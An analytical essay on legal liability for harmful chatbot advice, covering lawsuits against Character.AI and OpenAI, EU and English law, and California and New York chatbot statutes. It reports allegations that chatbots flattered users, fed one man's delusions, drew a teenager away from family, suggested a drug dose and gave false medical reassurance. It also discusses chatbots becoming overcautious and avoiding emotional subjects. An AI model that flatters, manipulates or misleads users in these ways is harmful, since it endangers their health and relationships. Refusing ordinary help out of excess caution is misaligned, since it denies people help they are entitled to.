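Suppose the man with neuropathy tells a chatbot about his condition, follows its advice to use hot rice, and burns his feet. The developer would argue that the answer is speech. The man's lawyers could reply that a chatbot that collects health facts and then ignores them is a defective product, or that the company was careless to let it answer this way. Under strict liability, he wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but he would have to persuade the court that his complaint is about the chatbot rather than an idea it expressed.

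### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities and professionals. He died by suicide less than a year later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become dependent on chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, that he believed they were real, and that they had sexual conversations with him.

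In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed these allegations were true and let all but one of the main claims proceed. Setzer was mostly role-playing, not seeking advice as a forager does, but the judge had to decide questions that any advice case would raise.

The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had challenged a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But the company also had to show that the output was speech. Its lawyers compared the app to video games and social media, and she objected that they hadn't explained the resemblance. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, the Supreme Court case about social media feeds. Barrett suggested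 that a person has chosen to exclude a message when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain position, but that perhaps nobody has when the platform leaves the decision to an AI. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the AI's decision, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech.

Conway's reasoning has a gap, because she accepted that the company could rely on listeners' rights but then looked for a human speaker who had chosen the message. If people have a right to receive words whoever or whatever produced them, as Barthold argues, the lack of a human speaker doesn't matter. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*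 (2025) that a government could forbid chatbots to express disfavoured political views if their output had no protection.

On product liability, Conway separated the app from the ideas expressed in it. She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the ride-hailing company's app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked, not about anything it expressed. Garcia objected both to content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and to design (the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms). Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

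The negligence claim also survived. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the company never had physical custody of Setzer, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. But under Florida law, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others can owe a duty to reduce it if they can control it. The complaint cited warnings from Google employees about an earlier model, including a concern that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway found these allegations sufficient.

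Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The Garcia case ended without a jury trial or a finding that the app was defective or had caused the death. Other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling, and Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope.

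### A defect in the design or in the idea?

Two verdicts against social media companies have encouraged lawyers to focus on design. On 24 March 2026, Meta lost a case in New Mexico over misleading the public about safety and endangering children, and was ordered to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The next day, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and awarded a young user $6 million, half of it as punishment. The California claimants complained of features such as endless scrolling and the timing of notifications, and didn't ask the jury to hold either company responsible for any particular post.

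Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* applies the same theory to Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, in which the alleged defect would be the lack of a mechanism to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice. Plaintiffs focus on design partly to avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Chatbot developers have a weaker argument for that protection anyway, because their own software composes the answers. It is unclear how much courts have considered this point. ArentFox Schiff says Conway rejected a Section 230 defence, but Bloomberg Government reported five months after her ruling that no defendant in the chatbot cases had yet raised one.

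Defenders of parity can correctly answer, as the Netflix judge remarked, that without the content there would be no claim. Nobody would have sued over a chatbot's memory or tone if its words had been harmless. But content can be necessary for an injury without being the defect. The Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product, even though a driver wouldn't have looked at a blank screen.

A better way to separate a feature from the words it delivers is to keep the feature and imagine different words. Endless scrolling could keep a teenager up all night whether the feed showed football or fashion, so it is a plausible defect in its own right. Flattery is similar, because a rule against building a chatbot that tells each of two quarrelling sisters that she was right doesn't favour either sister's opinion.

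The missing mechanism in the Nippon Life case is much harder to separate from content. It matters only because of what ChatGPT said about a settlement, and adding it would mean blocking answers on a subject. A plain factual mistake is even harder to separate. If a chatbot tells everyone that a certain poisonous mushroom is edible, the complaint is about the information, as it was in *Winter*. The claimant might blame the mistake on the system's bad design, but the design produces everything a chatbot writes. Conway came close to accepting this argument when she wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that would make every complaint about a chatbot's words a complaint about its design and remove her distinction between the two.

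Eugene Volokh told Bloomberg Government that a design claim based on emotional manipulation would cover most great literature, and that a jury shouldn't decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide too favourably. That is a good objection to liability for a moving story. But a chatbot can learn during a conversation that a user is suicidal and adapt its replies to that person, which Shakespeare couldn't do for a member of his audience.

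### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT not only provided information but also built a relationship with him and drew him away from the people who could have supported him. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents also argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

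Interaction affects what customers expect. Most people know that chatbots sometimes make things up, which helps OpenAI in a case about an isolated error. They are less likely to expect that a product with safeguards and a memory of their troubles will become less safe the longer they talk to it. According to ArentFox Schiff, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

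OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), over Raine's father's objection. The order paused all 12 until a judge could take charge of them together. The lawyers who asked for the grouping listed the alleged defects as memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, prompting users to keep talking, and availability at all hours. A printed book has none of these features, so the proceeding could become the most direct legal test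 of whether they matter. In October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers expected four new cases to join the proceeding.

One of the 12 cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. Both estates allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Soelberg's estate claims the chatbot assured him that he wasn't crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him.

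On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg denied OpenAI's request to pause or dismiss the federal case in deference to the one in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue. The ruling was a much smaller victory than some headlines suggested, because it decided only that request and didn't address whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

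The First Amendment is a central issue in a Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, had already sued OpenAI in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

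OpenAI's public defence is a form of the parity argument. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave only factual responses available from public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. This defence is good if the gunman asked separate questions that any curious person might ask. It is much weaker if he revealed his plan and the chatbot kept helping, since Tone, who defends parity, accepts that coaching someone through a known crime isn't protected. The conversation records should show which happened.

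*Winters v. OpenAI*, filed on 21 July 2026, involves something closer to ordinary advice. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary of the complaint, a pastor says he relied on ChatGPT for more than a year about chronic health problems. He alleges that it diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, wrote him a "personalized recovery plan", repeatedly told him that symptoms including dizziness and tenderness in the groin weren't serious, and used his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust. In July 2025, a massive blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. The complaint says his doctors blamed long immobility from following the chatbot's advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice also led him to delay getting care.

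If these allegations are true, the case shows the difference between mentioning someone's circumstances and taking them into account. A health website could have given the same false reassurance, but it couldn't have repeated it week after week in response to his new symptoms. The orders Winters wants would do much more than correct that fault. They include fixed refusals to diagnose or recommend treatment, which would also block correct answers, and the destruction of GPT-4o, the model he used.

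State governments have instead focused on OpenAI's marketing. Bernard and Hendrix describe suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed one in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and they also object to its presenting ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. The harms they allege include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A lawsuit over a company's own marketing largely avoids the dispute over whether a chatbot's answers are speech. It is also compatible with parity, since a publisher who falsely advertised that experts had checked every page of a mushroom guide could be liable too.

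### Foreseeing and causing the harm

A company can foresee that some users will come to harm without foreseeing which ones. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, the general risk was enough to create a duty. In the shooting case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what one particular man intended. Both points could be correct, and the outcome may depend on whether the court requires OpenAI to have foreseen the general risk or that man's intent.

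Unlike the maker of Dungeons & Dragons, a chatbot's developer may have received warning signs from the user. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline without intervening. If the family proves this, the company will have difficulty arguing that it could not have seen the danger. But a system may record a message without identifying it as a warning, and a phrase that looks like a clear warning after a death may have been one of millions of ambiguous phrases the system received that day.

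A developer may also foresee one kind of harm and not another. Seeborg observed that OpenAI's knowledge of the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself might differ from its knowledge of the risk that he would hurt his mother. Research can make a danger foreseeable from the date the research is published. ArentFox Schiff cites a Mount Sinai evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The evaluation would be useful evidence against OpenAI in a case about a later injury, but it doesn't show what the company knew about GPT-4o when Winters fell ill.

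The claimant must also prove causation, usually by showing that the injury more likely than not would have been avoided without the company's wrong. Statistics alone may not be enough. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 people with some illness suffer a serious complication without a chatbot, and 30 do when they use one. The chatbot has raised the risk by half and injured ten people, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 30 has only a one in three chance of having been injured because of the chatbot, so all 30 could lose their claims.

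Chat records can help fill this gap. A reader who burns himself has to persuade the court that he read a certain page and believed it, whereas a chatbot's user may have a dated record of his question, the advice and his reply that he would follow it. The record can also help the developer, as OpenAI hopes it will in the Raine case. It can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, so lawyers will still need evidence from family, friends and doctors.

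A deliberate act such as suicide usually breaks the chain of causation. This rule is less of a problem for claimants in cases about health advice, where a patient who rests because a chatbot told him to is doing what the advice was meant to make him do.

### A poultice left on for hours

A case in European law provides a good test of the parity argument. On 31 December 2016, a columnist from a religious order advised readers of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* to treat rheumatic pain by covering the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours. The column should have said two to five minutes. One reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, until severe pain from a toxic skin reaction made her take it off. She sued the publisher, Krone-Verlag.

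Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the newspaper was a defective product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU court ruled that it wasn't, because the advice was not part of the printed copy's inherent characteristics. The copy was a product, but the newspaper was only the medium for the advice. The court treated the advice itself as a service, which the EU's 1985 product liability directive didn't cover. It added that national law might still make someone liable on other grounds, such as fault.

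For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules. It expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. But the preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples.

If the newspaper printed the same misprint in 2027, the reader would probably still lose her product claim. Publishing the column in an e-book wouldn't change that. She would have to rely on national law and show, for instance, that the publisher had been careless in checking the column.

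Now suppose she asks a chatbot how long to leave the horseradish on, and it answers "two to five hours". The chatbot is a product under the new directive, but its answer is information. The developer would argue that the two are as separate as the newspaper and the column. She could reply that a newspaper only carries words somebody else wrote, whereas the chatbot produced this answer itself, which is what it is for. *Krone-Verlag* therefore doesn't settle her case.

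How the mistake arose could matter. If the chatbot accurately quoted the newspaper's misprint and named its source, it did much the same as a newspaper does. If it found a page that correctly said "minutes" and changed this to "hours", the fault looks more like that of a calculator that gets a sum wrong. If it gave the right duration but recommended the poultice after she had mentioned broken skin, the failure is in how the software handled what she told it, and the same sentence might be harmless in a newspaper. This last case is the best candidate for a defect that isn't simply false information.

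Even if a court accepts that an answer can reveal a defect, she must show that the chatbot lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The court would consider how the company presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. One wrong answer in a million might not be enough. The new directive gives claimants some help with proof by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury, so its rules could apply to some cases like those of the Raine and Setzer families.

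Its start date will also cause disputes. The old rules cover a chatbot placed on the market in November 2026, while the new ones cover one first released in January 2027. Courts will have to decide when an update changes an existing chatbot enough to make it a new product.

### Careless statements

A claim over a careless statement doesn't depend on whether software is a product. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced fare after his trip, although another page on the airline's website stated the correct rule.

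Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that the customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

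A German court took a similar view in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a chatbot on a cosmetic treatment company's website falsely described the company's two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under a law against misleading commercial practices, so it didn't have to prove that a patient had relied on the claims or been injured. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, held the company's doctors responsible and prohibited the claims. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

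Both decisions hold the company responsible because they treat a chatbot much like a web page. A business is usually responsible for statements on its own website about its fares or its doctors' qualifications, so it gains nothing by showing that a chatbot is just another page. The parity argument protects a developer only when it compares the chatbot's output with a publisher's general information about the world. OpenAI has no special knowledge of the pastor's blood clot, as an airline has of its own refund policy.

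According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars people who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Some English cases on careless statements distinguish personal advice from publication. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had relied on its published accounts when buying shares. The accounts were in general circulation, and people might use them for many purposes. An adviser who knows who will rely on a statement, and for what purpose, is much more likely to owe a duty, and chatbot users often give both pieces of information in their first message.

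No English court has yet decided whether chatbot providers owe such a duty. Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that existing principles support one. The hardest question is how far the duty would extend. In *Khan v. Meadows* (2021), a woman consulted a doctor to find out whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and was wrongly led to believe that she didn't. Her son was born with haemophilia and autism. The UK Supreme Court held the doctor liable for the costs of the haemophilia but not of the autism, because the consultation had been only about haemophilia.

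The same reasoning would limit a claim over the hot rice to harms the answer should have helped prevent. If a man mentions his numb feet and asks how to warm them safely, those harms include a burn but not a slip on spilled rice.

Wong thinks the extent of the duty depends largely on what the provider says its chatbot can do. Marketing it as an "intelligent assistant" suggests that users may expect the competence of a human secretary. Wong thinks courts should also consider the chatbot's own claims, but not all of them, because users can manipulate it into promising almost anything. For example, a user who tricks a chatbot into calling itself a surgeon shouldn't be able to hold the provider to a surgeon's standard of care.

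### What a disclaimer can do

Most chatbots come with a warning that they make mistakes. Such a warning helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it couldn't open the document, he had seen it produce made-up information before, and he soon established that the claim was false. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot capable of such mistakes was negligent in itself. Walters had suffered no financial loss.

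*Walters* is a weaker precedent for advice cases than it appears. The journalist didn't believe the answer, and the person who sued had never talked to ChatGPT. A patient who follows bad advice has believed it and, unlike the journalist, may have had no document to check it against. The warnings in *Walters* were also specific to the task, which made them much more informative than a line at the bottom of a patient's screen saying that AI can make mistakes.

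Warnings can also affect causation. Conway explained that under Florida law, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the user never read the warnings provided or already knew about the danger. Garcia avoided that problem at the first stage by alleging that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the risks. In an advice case, a developer will say that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The user can answer that he knew this in general but did not know that the chatbot would disregard the symptom he had just described.

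The English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964) established liability for careless statements. The bank in that case had given a careless reference about a customer's finances, but it didn't have to pay because it had stated that it took no responsibility for the reference. A business now can't use a contract term or a notice to exclude its liability to consumers for negligently causing death or personal injury. If a court considers it fair, a disclaimer might still protect a chatbot provider from a claim over a bad investment, but it wouldn't protect the provider from a claim over a burn that it negligently caused. The new EU directive likewise prevents manufacturers from contracting out of liability for defective products.

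A disclaimer's effect also depends on the rest of the conversation. Wong observes that it would be odd if someone who gave detailed medical advice for a fee could escape all responsibility with a general notice. Winters alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers became less frequent the longer he used it. If he can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that he should have kept them in mind.

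## Duties fitted to what the system does

Courts have to fit claims about chatbot injuries into existing legal categories. Legislators and scholars have more freedom, and some have proposed duties stricter than a publisher's but lighter than a doctor's. Each duty would apply because of something a chatbot does, such as remembering what a user said about their health.

Two conversations help to compare these duties. In one, a forager sends a photo of a mushroom whose base has snapped off, mentions that the rest are already in the pan, and asks whether he can eat them. In the other, a woman who has talked to a chatbot every night since her divorce writes that it understands her better than her sister does, and asks whether she should stop answering her sister's calls.

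### Between a book and a doctor

The lightest duty is to warn users clearly and let them decide. It applies because the developer knows that its chatbot makes mistakes users can't see. General warnings may do little, as the UK advice trial suggested. The woman may accept that chatbots flatter people in general and still believe that this one understands her. The forager needs a specific warning that nobody can rule out a death cap without seeing the base of the stem. But a chatbot can give that warning only if it has worked out what his photo lacks, which is part of an adviser's job.

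Pharmacists offer a more demanding model. They don't examine patients or choose their treatment, and American courts once expected little more of them than filling prescriptions correctly. That changed in cases such as *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002). Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin and similar painkillers, which the pharmacy had recorded in its computer. When she was prescribed a related drug, the computer raised an alert. The pharmacist overrode it without telling her or her doctor, and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a narrow duty to warn her. The pharmacy already had her allergy on record, and a phone call would have been enough to warn her.

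Other courts added to this duty. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's highest court ruled that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a Massachusetts pharmacy gave a customer a list of side effects but left out a significant one. The court held that a pharmacy that chooses to inform customers must do so completely.

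The death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, shows what such a duty might change. In May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom, a herbal drug, and asked whether Xanax would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose. He died hours later, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2026. Under a pharmacist's duty, ChatGPT could still have talked to him about drugs, but it would have had to refuse to suggest any dose, explain why his nausea might itself be a danger sign, and give him the number of a poison centre.

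The forager's case fits this model well. The missing base and the hot pan are like the allergy in the pharmacy's computer, and a warning takes only one sentence. The woman's case fits less well. Her nightly conversations slightly resemble early refills, but a pharmacist can compare refills with the rate the doctor prescribed, and there is no prescribed rate for talking to a chatbot.

The analogy has other weaknesses. A pharmacist who refuses to fill a prescription keeps the customer from getting the drug, but a chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't stop the user from eating the mushrooms. The rule in *Cottam* also applies only to those who choose to inform people, so on its own it would reward chatbots that say nothing.

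The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a duty of loyalty in his 2016 article "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment". A fiduciary must act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client. Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar, though narrower, duties because they invite people's trust and collect personal information from users who can't check how the companies use it. He and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid it to. A chatbot that secretly steers shoppers towards sponsored books would clearly breach such a duty.

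Loyalty matters a great deal in the woman's case. A developer that trains its chatbot to keep lonely people talking is using what she disclosed against her, even if every sentence the chatbot writes is true. Loyalty matters much less in the forager's case, because a company gains nothing by misidentifying his mushroom. Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known criticism of the proposal in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if profits depend on keeping users online.

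On a sliding scale, the duty would grow with what the chatbot has been told and how serious the harm could be. If the forager sent only a photo, the chatbot would have to identify the mushrooms honestly and admit its doubt. Once he mentioned the pan, it would have to tell him clearly not to eat them until an expert had seen them. The woman's first conversation would create little special duty. By the thirtieth, the chatbot would have enough information to recognise that she was withdrawing from her family, and it should at least not encourage her to withdraw further.

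Fitting duties to what the system does matches the moral difference between advising and publishing better than the other proposals do, but it is harder to apply because a company can't easily tell in advance how much care it will owe in a given conversation. It also gives developers a reason to build chatbots that forget what users tell them, unless the law also requires a chatbot to ask for the facts it obviously needs.

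| Position | What triggers the duty | What the forager is owed | What the woman is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a book | Nothing about the individual | No checked answer | Nothing |
| Buyer beware | Known tendency to make mistakes | A clear warning | A notice that it is an AI and may flatter her |
| Pharmacist | A known fact that makes an answer dangerous | A warning not to eat, with the reason and where to get help | Perhaps attention to a worsening pattern |
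| Information fiduciary | Trust, and disclosure of personal information | Little beyond ordinary care | No use of her loneliness to keep her online |
| Sliding scale | How much the chatbot has been told | More once he mentions the pan | More as the weeks pass |
| Treat it as a doctor | Taking on her or his case | A proper examination or a referral | Qualified care and follow-up |

The pharmacist's duty helps the forager most, because the danger to him is a mistake. The woman may be in danger from a chatbot that does exactly what its developer rewarded, so the fiduciary's duty helps her most. A law that adopted only one of these duties would not address the other kind of harm.

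### California's companion chatbot laws

Some American states already use a chatbot's features to decide which rules apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its operator must tell users that it is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

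A chatbot doesn't have to be sold as a companion to meet this definition. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do.

On 10 September 2026, California added a much more detailed law about children, named after Adam Raine. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the same definition. From July 2027, a company must either determine users' ages or give everyone the main protections meant for children. For a child, memory of earlier conversations must be off by default, sessions limited to one hour, and total use limited to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

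The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing certain things with a child. These include trying to diagnose or treat the child (unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device), encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of them, and using flattery "disproportionate to the context". If the woman were 16, her conversations would raise at least two of these concerns.

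Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The statute is more flexible. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This flexibility matters for a teenager who is afraid of their parents.

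A 16-year-old forager would get less from the law. Before releasing a chatbot, its operator must assess the risk of foreseeable physical harm to children and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it identifies. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents can't sue over a poor risk assessment, but they can sue if the chatbot lacks protective features related to risks the operator has identified. A child poisoned by a mushroom could therefore have a weaker claim if the operator never identified that risk.

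### New York's "ongoing, adaptive responses"

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system that people can write or speak to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This is very close to a definition of interactive advice. It excludes books, even warmly written ones, but seems to cover ChatGPT whatever the subject.

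The law bars operators from providing twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. Several match features that experiments have linked to influence or harm. The chatbot may not flatter the user, imply that it has a professional relationship with them or is an authority figure, or offer personal opinions. It also may not use information about the user's health or personal life from a previous session or from more than twelve hours ago. The bill gives a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny cites a news report that gave June.

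New York's rule on memory conflicts with the pharmacist's duty. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to penicillin and asks about a leftover antibiotic on Wednesday. Under the reasoning in *Happel*, the chatbot should take her allergy into account, but New York's law would treat this as an unsafe feature, with no exception for warnings. California's law avoids this problem by excluding information needed to keep the child safe from its definition of persistent memory. New York legislators had good reason to worry about memory, because memory profiles made several models more sycophantic, but their ban also covers useful memory.

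If the woman in New York hasn't passed an age check, her chatbot may not flatter her, claim a personal relationship with her or bring up what she wrote last week. Once she proves she is an adult, the law doesn't protect her. It barely protects the forager, with or without an age check, because no item on the list covers factual mistakes. A chatbot that calls a death cap edible breaks this law only if it also does something on the list, such as posing as the forager's own mycologist.

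The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Users can't sue under the law, although Bot Mutiny reports that an earlier version would have let injured users seek punitive damages.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws that predate chatbots and govern what a company tells the public and how it treats its customers. The eight states' suits, filed in October 2026, cover more than advertising. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Florida's June complaint likewise calls ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

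PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio doesn't by itself show sycophancy, because people may mostly ask questions to which the right answer is yes.

The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The incidents in the suits may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI released a version for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer.

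This approach suits the woman's complaint better than the forager's. She could say that the company sold her an imitation of care, while he would have to show that it had exaggerated how well its chatbot identifies mushrooms. A company that openly described its product's faults would have a good defence against a charge of deception, even if it never fixed them. Still, these suits can lead to design rules without a new statute. For example, the Associated Press reports that Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026.

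### What developers ask of their own models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, how vulnerable the people involved are, what the user's intentions appear to be from the conversation, and how much its help adds to what is freely available. The last factor applies the parity argument to a single answer, but it is only one of several. It supports telling the forager what a death cap looks like, because that information is already published, but it doesn't excuse misidentifying his mushroom, because no library held an identification of that particular mushroom.

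Anthropic also wants Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally while helping them find support elsewhere. For the woman, that means listening to her and taking an interest in whether she and her sister could talk. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to what people intend, alongside values that include honesty and care. It treats instructions as usually the best sign of what someone values. The woman's question may be an exception, since she could value her sister far more at other times than she does on a bad night.

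Both documents come closer to the sliding scale than any of the statutes, because they call for the model's response to reflect all the information it has about the situation. But the companies that wrote them can change them, and a user who gets bad advice can't sue merely because the model didn't follow them. They may still be useful evidence in a negligence case, since a developer can hardly call a precaution unreasonable after publicly asking its own model to take it.

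### Are these rules about features or about speech?

Critics say that legislators call something a "feature" in order to restrict speech, and the wording of New York's law supports them. Nine of its twelve unsafe features begin with the words "generate" and "outputs" or a close variant, so whether a chatbot has one of these depends on what it writes. A ban on personal opinions is hard to describe as anything but a rule about expression. The ban on endorsing suicide restricts one viewpoint, and *Chiles* made such restrictions harder to defend.

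Rules about memory, notifications and time limits can more plausibly be called design rules, since they apply whatever the chatbot writes. But they can still be challenged. A law that limited teenagers to two hours of reading a day would restrict speech, even though it applied equally to every book. California can reply that its limit is a default that a parent can lift. The Supreme Court struck down a law on violent video games that was also meant to protect children, so that purpose may not save either state's rules. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, expects groups to challenge stricter AI laws if they come close to First Amendment rights.

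The pharmacist's duty is probably easier to defend than a list of forbidden outputs. It requires a factual warning when the company already has the fact that makes the warning necessary, and a court would apply it only after an injury. A state could enforce it without forbidding any opinion or subject. A duty of loyalty can also be neutral if it restricts how a company uses someone's secrets but not which ideas the company may express.

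Breadth is a separate problem. The Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of New York's bill that used the same test, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that "ongoing, adaptive responses" covers every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. This seems largely right. The final law exempts research and technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects, a condition few general-purpose chatbots could meet. A broad definition does little harm if the duties attached to it are narrow, such as disclosing that the user is talking to an AI. It does more harm when the law attaches an undefined ban on "flattery", because the provider of a tutoring chatbot that praises a good essay can't be sure of complying.

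### Will developers just refuse?

New York's list could lead operators to make their chatbots avoid emotional subjects. If a teenager asks for help with an essay and adds that nothing matters any more, a good listener would ask what is wrong. A cautious operator might stop its chatbot from asking in case this counts as an "unsolicited" question about emotions, although there is a good argument that it responds directly to what the teenager wrote.

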